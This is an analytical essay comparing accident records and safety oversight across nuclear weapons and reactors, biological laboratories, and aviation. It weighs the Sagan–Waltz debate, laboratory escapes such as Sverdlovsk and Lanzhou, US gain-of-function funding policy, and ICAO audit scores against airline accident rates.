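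*Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) sets out the part of Waltz's case that rests on small arsenals. A few warheads are enough to deter an attack, because no enemy can be sure of finding and destroying them all. They are easy to move or hide, so their owner has less need to keep them ready for immediate launch. A small force also needs fewer bases, crews and movements, each of which is an opportunity for an accident. Knopf cites a 1997 article by Jordan Seng on the advantages that minor nuclear states have in controlling their weapons.

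Sagan replies that a state's interest in safety doesn't ensure that its armed forces act on it. He builds on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a study of high-risk industries. Perrow argues that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last and leaves no time to correct a mistake.

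Sagan also identifies organisational politics as a source of accident risk. Commanders may care more about readiness or promotion than about safety, and subordinates hide mistakes when their superiors look for someone to blame. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at an American base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without outside authority, and someone altered the evidence when investigators came.

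Backup systems can also create dangers. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling above its early-warning radar base at Thule, in Greenland, to check whether any loss of contact meant a broken cable or a Soviet attack. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed and caused a nuclear explosion, the explosion would have seemed to confirm an attack. In January 1968 a B-52 did crash near Thule. The conventional explosives in its bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

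Sagan gives five reasons why new nuclear states will face greater risks than the old ones.

Some countries that develop nuclear weapons lack the money and organisation to design safe ones. UN inspectors judged that Iraq's planned bomb was so unstable that a rifle bullet might set it off. Many countries build their weapons in secret, which prevents outside scrutiny and full-scale testing. South African engineers concluded that their first, untested device could not meet the safety rules they were drafting. Rival new nuclear powers also tend to be neighbours, so they have only minutes to check whether an alarm is false.

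The remaining reasons concern who controls the weapons. A leader who fears being killed in a first strike may let local commanders decide when to fire, as Saddam Hussein did with chemical and biological weapons in the Gulf War. Unrest can also lead to reckless decisions. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the head of China's nuclear weapons programme fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across the country, partly because a visible success would help protect the programme.

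Only Sagan's point about resources directly concerns low standards. A careful state that borders its enemy would have just as little warning time. Raising the standards of new nuclear states would therefore leave much of the risk Sagan describes in place.

Sagan treats the United States as a hard test for his theory. Its armed forces are professional and under civilian control, so if they had many near-accidents, other countries should have more. But the United States also had an enormous arsenal on high alert, which Perrow's theory predicts is dangerous. A state with thirty bombs in storage has a much simpler system. Sagan concedes much of this, writing that the problems will stay largely dormant while new states keep their weapons unassembled. He wants the United States and Russia to imitate the new states that keep small arsenals with the warheads stored apart. By his own account, an arsenal's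 size and readiness may affect accident risk more than how recently the state acquired it.

### What the American and Soviet records add

In 1981 the US Department of Defense published a list of 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. One happened near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, when a B-52 broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of the bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

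The last accident on the list happened near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, after the United States had been handling nuclear weapons for 35 years. A technician servicing a Titan II missile dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

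These cases show that wealth and experience are not enough to prevent nuclear accidents, but they are weaker evidence about accident rates. Declassified figures for the size of the arsenal imply roughly 600,000 weapon-years between 1950 and 1980, or about one listed accident for every 19,000 weapon-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents for a state with 150 weapons would be 0.2 in 25 years. At five times that rate, the expected number would be one, and the state would still have a 37 per cent chance of having none. The absence of a known serious accident in India or Pakistan is therefore weak support for Waltz.

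Weapon-years are also a poor measure of exposure. Most of the 32 accidents involved aircraft. The Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air in 1968, and the list has only one accident in the following twelve years, though the country still had more than 20,000 weapons. Safer weapon designs probably contributed to the drop in accidents. Even so, how often an armed force moves its weapons seems to matter much more than how many it owns. This supports Waltz's point about small arsenals, as long as their owners leave them in storage.

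The official list omits many incidents. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser cites an internal study that found at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons had been involved in significant incidents or accidents between 1950 and early 1968. Most of these events were probably minor, but the difference shows how much a count depends on who defines an accident.

There is no comparable official Soviet list. The known Soviet accidents are mainly submarine losses that other countries detected or that happened near those countries. K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with nuclear missiles on board. K-219 sank off Bermuda in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube, and the Komsomolets sank off Norway in 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes. The United States also lost a submarine with nuclear torpedoes, the Scorpion, in 1968.

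Few Soviet bomber accidents with nuclear weapons are known. This could be because the Soviet Union did not keep armed bombers constantly in the air as the Americans did, or because it concealed its accidents. It did conceal a missile disaster for almost thirty years. In 1960 a new missile, which carried no nuclear warhead, exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan during a rushed test and killed scores of people.

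### India's accidental missile launch

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed near Mian Channu, about 120 kilometres from the border, and killed no one. It carried no warhead, and experts identified it as a BrahMos, which India uses as a conventional weapon. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, after an inquiry found that officers had not followed standard procedures, the government dismissed three of them.

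The launch fits Sagan's warning about neighbours. The missile was over Pakistan for only a few minutes, and Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it what had happened. If the same mistake had happened during a border crisis, Pakistani commanders might have taken it for the start of an attack. But Pakistan did not retaliate, as Waltz would expect of a state that fears nuclear war.

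One case doesn't give either side much support. Established powers also fire missiles by mistake. During a NATO exercise in 1992, the American aircraft carrier Saratoga hit a Turkish destroyer with two missiles and killed five of its crew. Nobody has published a count of how many missiles each country maintains and how often, so the Indian launch can't be used to estimate an accident rate. It does show that a democracy that had been a declared nuclear power for more than twenty years could fail at a routine procedure and then take two days to explain the launch to the neighbour it had hit.

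Knopf warns against basing policy on whichever theory is right more often. Even if Waltz is right about nearly every new nuclear state, a single exception could cause more harm than all the successes prevented. The costs of reactor accidents give the same reason for caution, since one event outweighs all the others.

### Telling the causes apart

The effect of a low safety standard is easiest to see when other conditions are nearly the same. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about the same height, but it shut down safely. Its owner, a smaller company under the same regulator, had built it on ground almost five metres higher. National wealth, reactor technology and secrecy can't explain that difference.

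The effects of low safety standards are harder to separate from those of secrecy in the Soviet Union. Secrecy was one reason standards were low in practice, because it kept the lessons of the Leningrad reactor accident from people who needed them. It also makes Soviet accident counts too low, so they can't be used to measure the harm from low standards.

The effects of immature technology are hard to separate from the effects of being a leading nuclear country. Of the 15 costliest accidents in the data of Wheatley and colleagues, 11 happened before 1980, and 14 were in Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union or Japan. Several were at plants that made material for weapons. But the pioneers also ran most of the world's nuclear plants in those years, so these accidents could reflect new technology, the number of plants in operation or the haste of an arms race. Reactor age alone is a poor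 guide to the three famous accidents. The reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months and Chernobyl Unit 4 for a little over two years, while the oldest reactor at Fukushima was forty years old.

Measuring how much lower standards add to a follower's accident rate requires followers with mature technology, many reactor-years and honest reporting. South Korea meets the first two conditions and has no accidents on Sovacool's list, but in 2012 managers at its Kori plant concealed for about a month that a reactor had lost all power. India's recorded accident rate is high, but the reason is uncertain. China now has enough reactor-years, but outsiders have few ways to check its record.

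## What do accidents in biological laboratories show?

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes are cheaper and far more numerous than reactors, so there are many more accidents to compare. Those accidents are also easier to hide. Many countries sort these laboratories into four biosafety levels, based on how easily the microbes spread and how much harm they do. According to GAO's summary of the American system, staff at level 1 wear coats and gloves at an open bench, while work with airborne, life-threatening agents that have no vaccine or treatment requires level 4, an airtight room with filtered exhaust.

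Scientists and governments dispute the origin of COVID-19, and the argument about uneven standards does not rest on it.

### Sverdlovsk and the 1977 influenza

In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory during the daytime. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that he had heard second-hand that technicians removed a clogged exhaust filter without recording it in the log, so the next shift started the machinery without one.

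No outside inspector could have noticed the missing filter, because the laboratory's work was secret. It violated the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had joined. The KGB later took the hospital records. This is strong evidence that secrecy removes checks on safety, but the case involved the largest biological weapons programme in the world, not a newcomer struggling to catch up.

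An influenza outbreak two years earlier may have done far more harm. An H1N1 strain absent since 1957 reappeared in northern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union later that year and spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 25, who had no immunity to it. By a common but rough estimate, 700,000 people died. The strain's genes closely matched those of viruses from around 1950. A virus that spreads from person to person for 27 years accumulates many mutations, so this one had probably been frozen for most of that time.

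The H1N1 influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 could have come from a laboratory freezer and infected a worker. It could also have spread from a trial of a live vaccine that hadn't been weakened enough, or survived in ice in nature. In 1978 Chinese scientists ruled out a laboratory accident because the laboratories concerned had not worked with such strains recently, if at all. The virologist Peter Palese later reported that a leading Chinese colleague had told him of vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, also thought a vaccine trial more likely than a laboratory escape.

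A failed vaccine trial would still be an accident, since nobody meant to start a pandemic. There was little international oversight to prevent such an accident, and the World Health Organization did not publish its first laboratory biosafety manual until 1983. But without knowing who was responsible, we can't tell whether their standards were low for the time.

### The SARS infections of 2003 and 2004

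The SARS infections allow a closer comparison, because laboratories in three places had accidents with the same virus within nine months. WHO declared the SARS epidemic over in July 2003. In August a student in Singapore caught the virus from a sample that should have contained only West Nile virus. In December a researcher at a military institute near Taipei, hurrying to leave for a conference, caught it while cleaning up spilled waste without full protection. In the spring of 2004, workers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing became infected after colleagues took virus into an ordinary laboratory, wrongly believing they had killed it.

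Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, attribute all three accidents to procedural errors. They list one case in Singapore, with 84 people exposed, one in Taiwan, with 74 exposed, and 11 in Beijing, with 747 exposed. One of the infected workers in Beijing was a student, whose mother caught the disease while nursing her and died. The student also infected a nurse, who passed it on.

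*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that the Taiwanese accident happened in a level 4 laboratory and the other two in level 3 laboratories. Level 4 is the highest containment level, but it did not protect the researcher in Taiwan, who had skipped a step. The paper counts only four Chinese cases, probably because it leaves out people who caught the disease from laboratory staff.

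Oversight was weak in all three places. Singapore was already rich but had no law specifically on dangerous pathogens until 2005. China issued national rules for pathogen laboratories in November 2004, after punishing several officials over the Beijing outbreak. That response doesn't fit well with Drexel and Kelley's claim that China forgets its disasters, although new rules don't prove that practice became safer. The three accidents differed most in how soon anyone noticed them. The Beijing student fell ill in late March, and the authorities did not announce a suspected case until nearly a month later. With only three accidents, luck could also explain why the virus spread in one city and not in the other two.

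### Failures under established regulators

In August 2007 cattle near Pirbright in southern England caught foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock but very rarely people. The virus came from a site that a government-funded research institute shared with a vaccine manufacturer. Contaminated wastewater had leaked from the site's old, damaged drains. The disease reached eight farms and cost the government and the livestock industry roughly £150 million.

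Britain had a strict licensing system for foot-and-mouth virus. But people at the site had known for years that the drains needed work, and the parties had not agreed on who would pay. The ministry that licensed and inspected the institute was also one of its main customers. This conflict of interest resembled that of the Soviet and Japanese nuclear regulators, and it arose even though Britain had a free press and a long record of animal disease control. The government later moved the inspections to an independent safety agency.

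American federal laboratories had three safety lapses in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live ones. Another CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with a more dangerous one and sent it to a government poultry laboratory. Workers clearing a cold storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox, a virus that only two laboratories in the world are allowed to keep.

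Blacksell and colleagues list no infections from these lapses at the CDC. The lapses were still serious, because the CDC helps enforce the American rules on handling such agents, and its staff had money, training and binding regulations. In 2015, a US Army site in Utah was found to have made the same mistake. It had been sending out live anthrax that was not fully inactivated.

The accident with the most known victims happened in Lanzhou, China, in the summer of 2019 and infected 10,528 people. A state-owned vaccine factory used expired disinfectant, which failed to sterilise its exhaust, and live *Brucella* bacteria drifted over the surrounding area. The bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease with fever and joint pain that can last for months but rarely spreads between people.

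The authorities disclosed the outbreak in December 2019 and withdrew the factory's licences for the vaccine, but they gave the full number of infections only about a year later. That delay fits the complaint about Chinese secrecy. The factory's use of expired disinfectant is consistent with GAO's finding that Chinese documents on high-risk agents resemble American ones, since a factory can fail to follow adequate rules.

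The Lanzhou accident differed from the American lapses partly because it happened at a vaccine factory. Such factories grow microbes in much larger amounts than research laboratories do, so one failure can release far more of them. Four of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found came from vaccine plants, one in Lanzhou and the others in India, Belgium and the Netherlands.

### What the published counts contain

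Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and media reports in English, Chinese and German for accidents between January 2000 and September 2021. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. Procedural errors caused 69 per cent of the infections. The United States had 238 of the infections, or 77 per cent.

A single *Salmonella* outbreak, which affected students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones across 38 states, accounts for 109 of these infections. Without it, the American share falls to 65 per cent. The United States also had seven of the 16 escapes, more than any other country, but countries rank very differently by number of victims.

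| Place | Escapes | Escapes that stayed inside the laboratory | Human cases listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 4 | None |
| China | 2 | 0 | 10,539 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | None |
| Singapore and Taiwan | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Belgium and the Netherlands | 2 | 0 | None |
| India | 1 | 0 | 8 or 10 |

Lanzhou accounts for nearly all the human cases, much as Fukushima dominates the cost of nuclear accidents. The United States would rank as the most dangerous country by number of escapes, and China by number of infections, but neither ranking adjusts for how much laboratory work each country does.

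All four escapes that stayed indoors happened in American laboratories. If location made no difference to which escapes stayed inside, the chance of this would be about 2 per cent. It is hard to believe that no laboratory in China, India or Britain let a microbe out of its cabinet in more than twenty years. A more likely explanation is that American institutions publish small lapses, while elsewhere the public hears of an escape only when it reaches the outside world.

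### How much goes unreported

Canadian data give a rough measure of how many infections published records miss. Canadian law requires licensed laboratories to report infections to a national agency. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents from those six years in which someone became infected. Blacksell and colleagues' search of public sources found only three Canadian cases in almost 22 years. The official system recorded about 11 times as many infections per year as that search did. The definitions may differ, and the infection rate may have changed, but a gap of that size in a well-regulated country suggests that most infections never appear in a journal or newspaper.

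Most of the people infected in the Canadian cases were well educated and had worked with pathogens for years, so inexperience alone may not explain the accidents. But experienced staff may do more of the hazardous work, so their share of the infections does not show how likely they are to have an accident when doing the same work as others.

According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013), the US CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of them involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. About 10,600 people had permission to work with the most tightly controlled agents in 2010. If that number was similar in the other years, there was roughly one infection for every 6,800 worker-years. Comparable figures for countries with weak oversight are hard to find, because the inspectors who enforce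 the rules usually also collect the numbers.

The number of infections found also depends on how hard researchers look. In 1951 Sulkin and Pike surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories and identified 1,342 infections, over four times as many as Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide for this century. Better practice since then probably explains some of the difference, but a survey also finds cases that nobody published. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and found 712 cases, more than twice Blacksell's total. The three extra years are unlikely to account for all of that increase. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, which catalogues accidents with dangerous agents, notes that none of the earlier lists is complete, partly because they depend on laboratories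 reporting their own mistakes.

Blacksell and colleagues list only five laboratory infections in Africa, all in South Africa, and five in South America. These continents have fewer advanced laboratories, but many of their hospitals and clinics handle tuberculosis, brucellosis and other infections every day. Doctors may also not realize that an infection came from a laboratory if the disease is common in the community. Low numbers from countries with little oversight are therefore weak evidence of how safe their laboratories are.

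According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, many experts consider the risk of escape low where regulation is well developed and strongly enforced. This is plausible, because inspections can find a broken drain before it leaks. But the published counts can't confirm it, because strong enforcement also uncovers more of the accidents that happen.

### Where new laboratories are opening

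King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* mapped level 4 laboratories, where the most hazardous work takes place, and how governments supervise them. It counted 51 in operation, three under construction and 15 planned. That made 69 in 27 countries, up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. Nine countries had announced 12 new laboratories since the start of the pandemic, and five of those countries would be getting their first. About three-quarters of the level 4 laboratories with known locations are in cities.

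The project scored the 27 countries on their written rules for biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research. Biosafety rules were much stronger than biosecurity rules. Only one country had comprehensive legislation for overseeing dual-use research. Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven*, a trade-press summary, reports that seven countries received a "good" score overall.

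The researchers used separate measures of governance and stability to judge whether countries could put their rules into practice. Most countries with working level 4 laboratories scored well, but most planned laboratories were in countries with relatively low scores. This supports Danzig's concern about the direction of diffusion. Cost is also a weaker barrier to building these laboratories than to building reactors, because about half of them are smaller than 200 square metres, roughly the size of a singles tennis court.

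The scores are forecasts of accident risk, and nobody has shown that countries with lower scores have more accidents per experiment. The under-reporting just described would make this hard to test. Some planned laboratories may also never open. GAO counted 19 countries and Taiwan with working level 4 laboratories in 2026, and only four more countries planning or building one.

The map also gives reason to worry about countries with strong governance. King's College London identified 57 laboratories that call themselves "level 3 plus", 40 of them in Europe and North America. They add precautions to an ordinary level 3 laboratory for especially risky work, most often with bird flu. Laboratories of this kind have also done gain-of-function research, which makes a microbe more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread, to study how it might evolve. No international guidance defines the extra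 precautions, so laboratories largely choose their own, and there is little or no research on whether they are enough.

### How the rules differ

Canada requires a licence for work with human pathogens, regardless of who funds it. China's 2021 biosecurity law allows only organisations registered in China to carry out high- and medium-risk biotechnology research, and they must first get approval for the work or register it with the authorities. American rules depend much more on who funds the research. Federal regulations backed by legal penalties cover a list of the most dangerous agents, but NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering bind only institutions that receive NIH funding for such research. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that many experiments with level 3 pathogens come under neither system, so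 some American laboratories doing this work are not registered with the government.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), that directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any other country without adequate oversight. The order also ended funding for other biological research there that could threaten health or security. Within the United States, it suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, which was due within 120 days, by early September 2025.

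The new United States Government policy (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that produces one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and could seriously harm society as a result. The policy bans federal funding for such work anywhere. An independent body must review research that might produce one of these outcomes to check that it stays outside the prohibited category.

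The policy prohibits federal funding of any biological research in a country of concern or with a listed foreign institution or person. In other foreign countries, an agency may fund potentially threatening research only after assessing the risk and checking that the institution meets American oversight standards. An institution that violates the policy can lose federal research funding for up to five years.

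The policy does not ban privately funded work. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous research that others pay for, while the government only strongly encourages other institutions to adopt similar checks. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy but notes that it doesn't name the countries of concern. Agencies have until 17 November 2026 to publish a list and guidance for research institutions. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place.

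NIH is also revising its ordinary safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, with comments open until 19 October. The draft would require institutions to report every incident at level 3 or 4 and any suspected laboratory infection (NIH, 2026, table of changes). If NIH adopts it, the recorded number of American accidents will probably rise even if laboratories become safer. The new duties would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

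### Would a funding ban prevent accidents?

A ban prevents an accident only if the work stops or moves somewhere safer. Suppose a share m of the banned work continues, with other funding or in another country, at k times its previous accident rate. The remaining risk is m·k times the original, so the ban reduces risk if m·k is below 1. If the work that continues is three times as dangerous as before, the ban increases risk when more than a third of the work continues.

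Neither number is known. The United States withheld funding from October 2014 to December 2017 for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that work stopped and how much went abroad. The effect probably varies by place. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so m may be small for American universities that would struggle to replace its grants. A private company in the same city could take up some of the work, possibly without registering it.

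In China, m is probably close to 1 for any research the government wants, because the government can pay for it. The White House complains that American agencies had little oversight of the Chinese work they funded. If so, ending the grants removes little oversight, and k is also close to 1. The ban would then change who pays for the research without changing the risk much. If American grants did bring better training and reporting, ending them would make the remaining work more dangerous.

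The policy's treatment of other countries is more promising. A foreign laboratory that needs American money can keep it by meeting American standards, which gives it a reason to improve that a complete ban does not. Some work may then continue at a lower accident rate. This benefit depends on inspections, because an agency that checks only documents could approve a laboratory that has excellent written rules but uses expired disinfectant.

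Some American critics object to the domestic ban for a different reason. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that the policy's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, sees the policy as a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards, but would rather pay for safer facilities and training at home than prohibit research. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, a response to the 2025 order by the security institute NTI, also found that the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

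This objection is strong for work that leads to vaccines or treatments, and the policy says it does not prohibit developing essential medical products. The objection is weaker for experiments whose main result is a more dangerous virus. Wain-Hobson cites the bird flu experiments of Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who made the virus spread between ferrets through the air. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam and Kawaoka in Wisconsin, so a rule aimed only at countries with weak oversight would have allowed both experiments.

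## What do aviation and shipping show, where standards and accidents are both measured?

Accident rates can be measured more reliably for airlines than for laboratories, which seldom report how much hazardous work they do, or for reactors, which have too few serious accidents. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had dozens of accidents, and a UN agency publishes scores for how well each government supervises them. Shipping records are less complete, but they cover thousands of accidents, and researchers can use them to compare ships registered in strict and lax countries.

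Aviation and shipping accidents are far smaller than the disasters Danzig has in mind. An air crash usually kills at most a few hundred people, nearly all of them on board. Oversight that prevents ordinary crashes might still fail to prevent a rare catastrophe, so these industries provide better evidence about accident rates than about worst cases.

### How auditors score a government

The UN agency ICAO began auditing national aviation regulators in 1999, after accidents had increased in the late 1980s and 1990s. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains the method. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight subjects, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation, and eight parts of an oversight system, from having an aviation law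 to resolving known safety problems. If a government can't produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors mark the answer unsatisfactory. Its "effective implementation" score is

score = (satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A state that satisfies the auditors on 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70 per cent. The score applies to the regulator, and an airline may be safer than its regulator requires. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, the public database of scores, warns that even a "significant safety concern" about a state does not necessarily mean that its airlines or airports are deficient.

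States' average score was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier. ICAO once set a target of 85 per cent by 2026 for every state. States scored lowest on accident investigation, at 56.05 per cent, because many lack the laws, staff and money for it.

Governments do much better at writing rules than at enforcing them. In West and Central Africa the average score for aviation legislation is 83 per cent, almost the same as the 85 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. The average scores for resolving safety problems that inspectors have found are 36 and 70 per cent respectively. GAO's comparison of biosafety documents could not have detected a difference of this kind.

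A single audit is a rough measure, though. Of 89 repeat audits over ten years, 50 gave a higher score than the previous audit, by 21 points on average, and 39 gave a lower one, by 15 points on average. ICAO takes the net improvement as a sign that its programme works. Some of the improvement may be chance, because ICAO chooses which states to audit partly by their previous results, and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one.

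### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

ICAO reported in its first annual safety report that the scores "correlate with accident rates" (quoted in Werfelman, 2012, *Monitoring Safety*), but the quotation doesn't include the strength of the correlation. In a master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, Spence (2013) found that states complying with more of ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their airline industry.

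A later analysis by Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that are usually low but occasionally very high. In simplified form, such a model is

ln(expected deaths) = a + b·(compliance) + c·(GDP) + d·(population)

If b is negative, each extra point of compliance multiplies expected deaths by e^b, which is less than 1. The analysis found that fatalities were related to compliance, GDP and population. This is good evidence that the link between compliance and fatalities exists and is not only a matter of wealth, but statistical significance doesn't measure how many crashes a better regulator would prevent.

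Regional accident rates at least indicate how large the differences are. The table uses figures from the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), which assigns each accident to the region where the airline is registered. Rates are accidents per million flights. The last column gives the share of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 that governments completed as the rules require.

| Region | Accidents in 2025 | Rate in 2025 | Average rate, 2021–2025 | Jets only, 2021–2025 | Investigations completed |
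|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 7.86 | 9.37 | 5.37 | 19% |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 4 | 2.74 | 2.26 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 1.25 | 60% |
| North America | 16 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 78% |
| Europe | 11 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 75% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 67% |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 68% |
| North Asia | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 67% |
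| World | 51 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.98 | 63% |

Africa's five-year accident rate is about seven times the world average. Part of the reason is that African airlines rely more on turboprops, propeller aircraft that often serve small airfields. Worldwide, turboprops have nearly four times the accident rate of jets. The rates imply that turboprops make about 44 per cent of African flights and 11 per cent of flights worldwide. If African airlines had the world's average accident rate for each type of aircraft, their overall rate would be about 2.2 per million flights, so the mix of aircraft explains only about a tenth of the gap.

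Older aircraft, mountains, storms and poor airports could explain more of the difference in regional accident rates, and several of these are more common where incomes are low. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of the world's accidents in 2025, and that solid obstacles near runways probably made some of them fatal. A government that can't afford inspectors usually can't afford to clear the area around runways, so the regional rates can't show how much harm weak oversight causes by itself.

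Overall audit scores are also a poor predictor of these regional differences in accident rates. The average of ICAO's eight subject scores is about 64 or 65 per cent in its two African regions and 67 per cent in its Asia-Pacific region, although Africa's accident rate is many times higher. The gap in scores is much larger for resolving known safety problems, where both African regions score below 40 per cent and Asia-Pacific scores 57. This is only weak evidence that enforcement matters more than legislation, because ICAO and IATA draw their regions differently and ICAO's averages give a Pacific island with a handful of flights the same weight as China.

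### Why raw comparisons mislead

Failing to adjust for the number of flights can reverse the apparent effect of good government. Khadivar and colleagues compared airlines in years when they had an accident with airlines in years when they had none. The airlines with accidents came from countries with slightly less corruption, better law enforcement and better airports, but those countries had about 3.6 times as many flights. In regressions that adjusted for size, airlines from countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better infrastructure had fewer accidents. Khadivar and colleagues had to estimate how much each airline flew from its revenue, because nobody publishes comparable flight figures for every airline.

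Small numbers also make accident figures hard to interpret. All four of the CIS accidents in 2025 involved turboprops, which made only about 4 per cent of the region's flights. Africa's risk of dying in a crash was zero in 2024 and the highest of any region in 2025, on fewer than a million flights. A single accident can dominate even the global figures. ICAO counted 387 deaths in 2025, of which 260, including 19 people on the ground, came from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June.

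Accident counts also depend on how an accident is defined. For 2025, ICAO counted 85 accidents on scheduled flights, while IATA counted 51 on scheduled and charter flights because it leaves out accidents with minor damage. IATA's threshold is $1 million of damage or 10 per cent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower.

North Asia, which in IATA's figures is mostly China, has the lowest accident rate. With roughly six million flights a year, it had one accident in 2025, and would have had about eight at North America's five-year rate. Minor damage may be under-reported or cheaper to repair in China, but a crash that destroys an airliner is hard to hide. Chinese airlines had a series of fatal crashes in the early 1990s but now have a better record than American ones, which is difficult to reconcile with a general claim that Chinese secrecy makes technology dangerous. Secrecy remains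 a problem in Chinese aviation, however. More than three years after a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022 and killed 132 people, investigators had published no final report.

These airlines had help that a secret weapons programme would not get. They fly mostly Western aircraft, so thousands of foreign pilots and engineers find faults in the same models, and other governments can inspect their planes when they land at foreign airports.

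New companies can be more dangerous than old ones even under the same regulator. Khadivar and colleagues review studies that found airlines entering the American market had worse safety records in the early 1990s than established carriers.

Airlines that pass outside safety audits also have lower accident rates. IATA requires all its eligible members to pass its safety audit, and other airlines can volunteer for it. In 2025, airlines on the audit's register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Careful, well-funded airlines are more likely to volunteer, so some of the difference would exist without the audit. IATA also has an interest in the result. In 2024, its members had a lower accident rate than the industry as a whole but a slightly higher fatality risk.

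### What ratings and bans have changed

Rich countries can pressure weak regulators by limiting access to their markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates governments instead of airlines. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, FAA inspectors look at a country's laws, funding, staff and record of resolving problems, and especially at how it supervises flights to the United States. The pressure may therefore do less to protect passengers on that country's domestic flights.

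The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The list followed crashes such as the 2004 Flash Airlines crash in Egypt, which killed 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but French travellers didn't know. The EU often bans every airline that a country licenses because it doesn't trust the country's regulator to supervise them.

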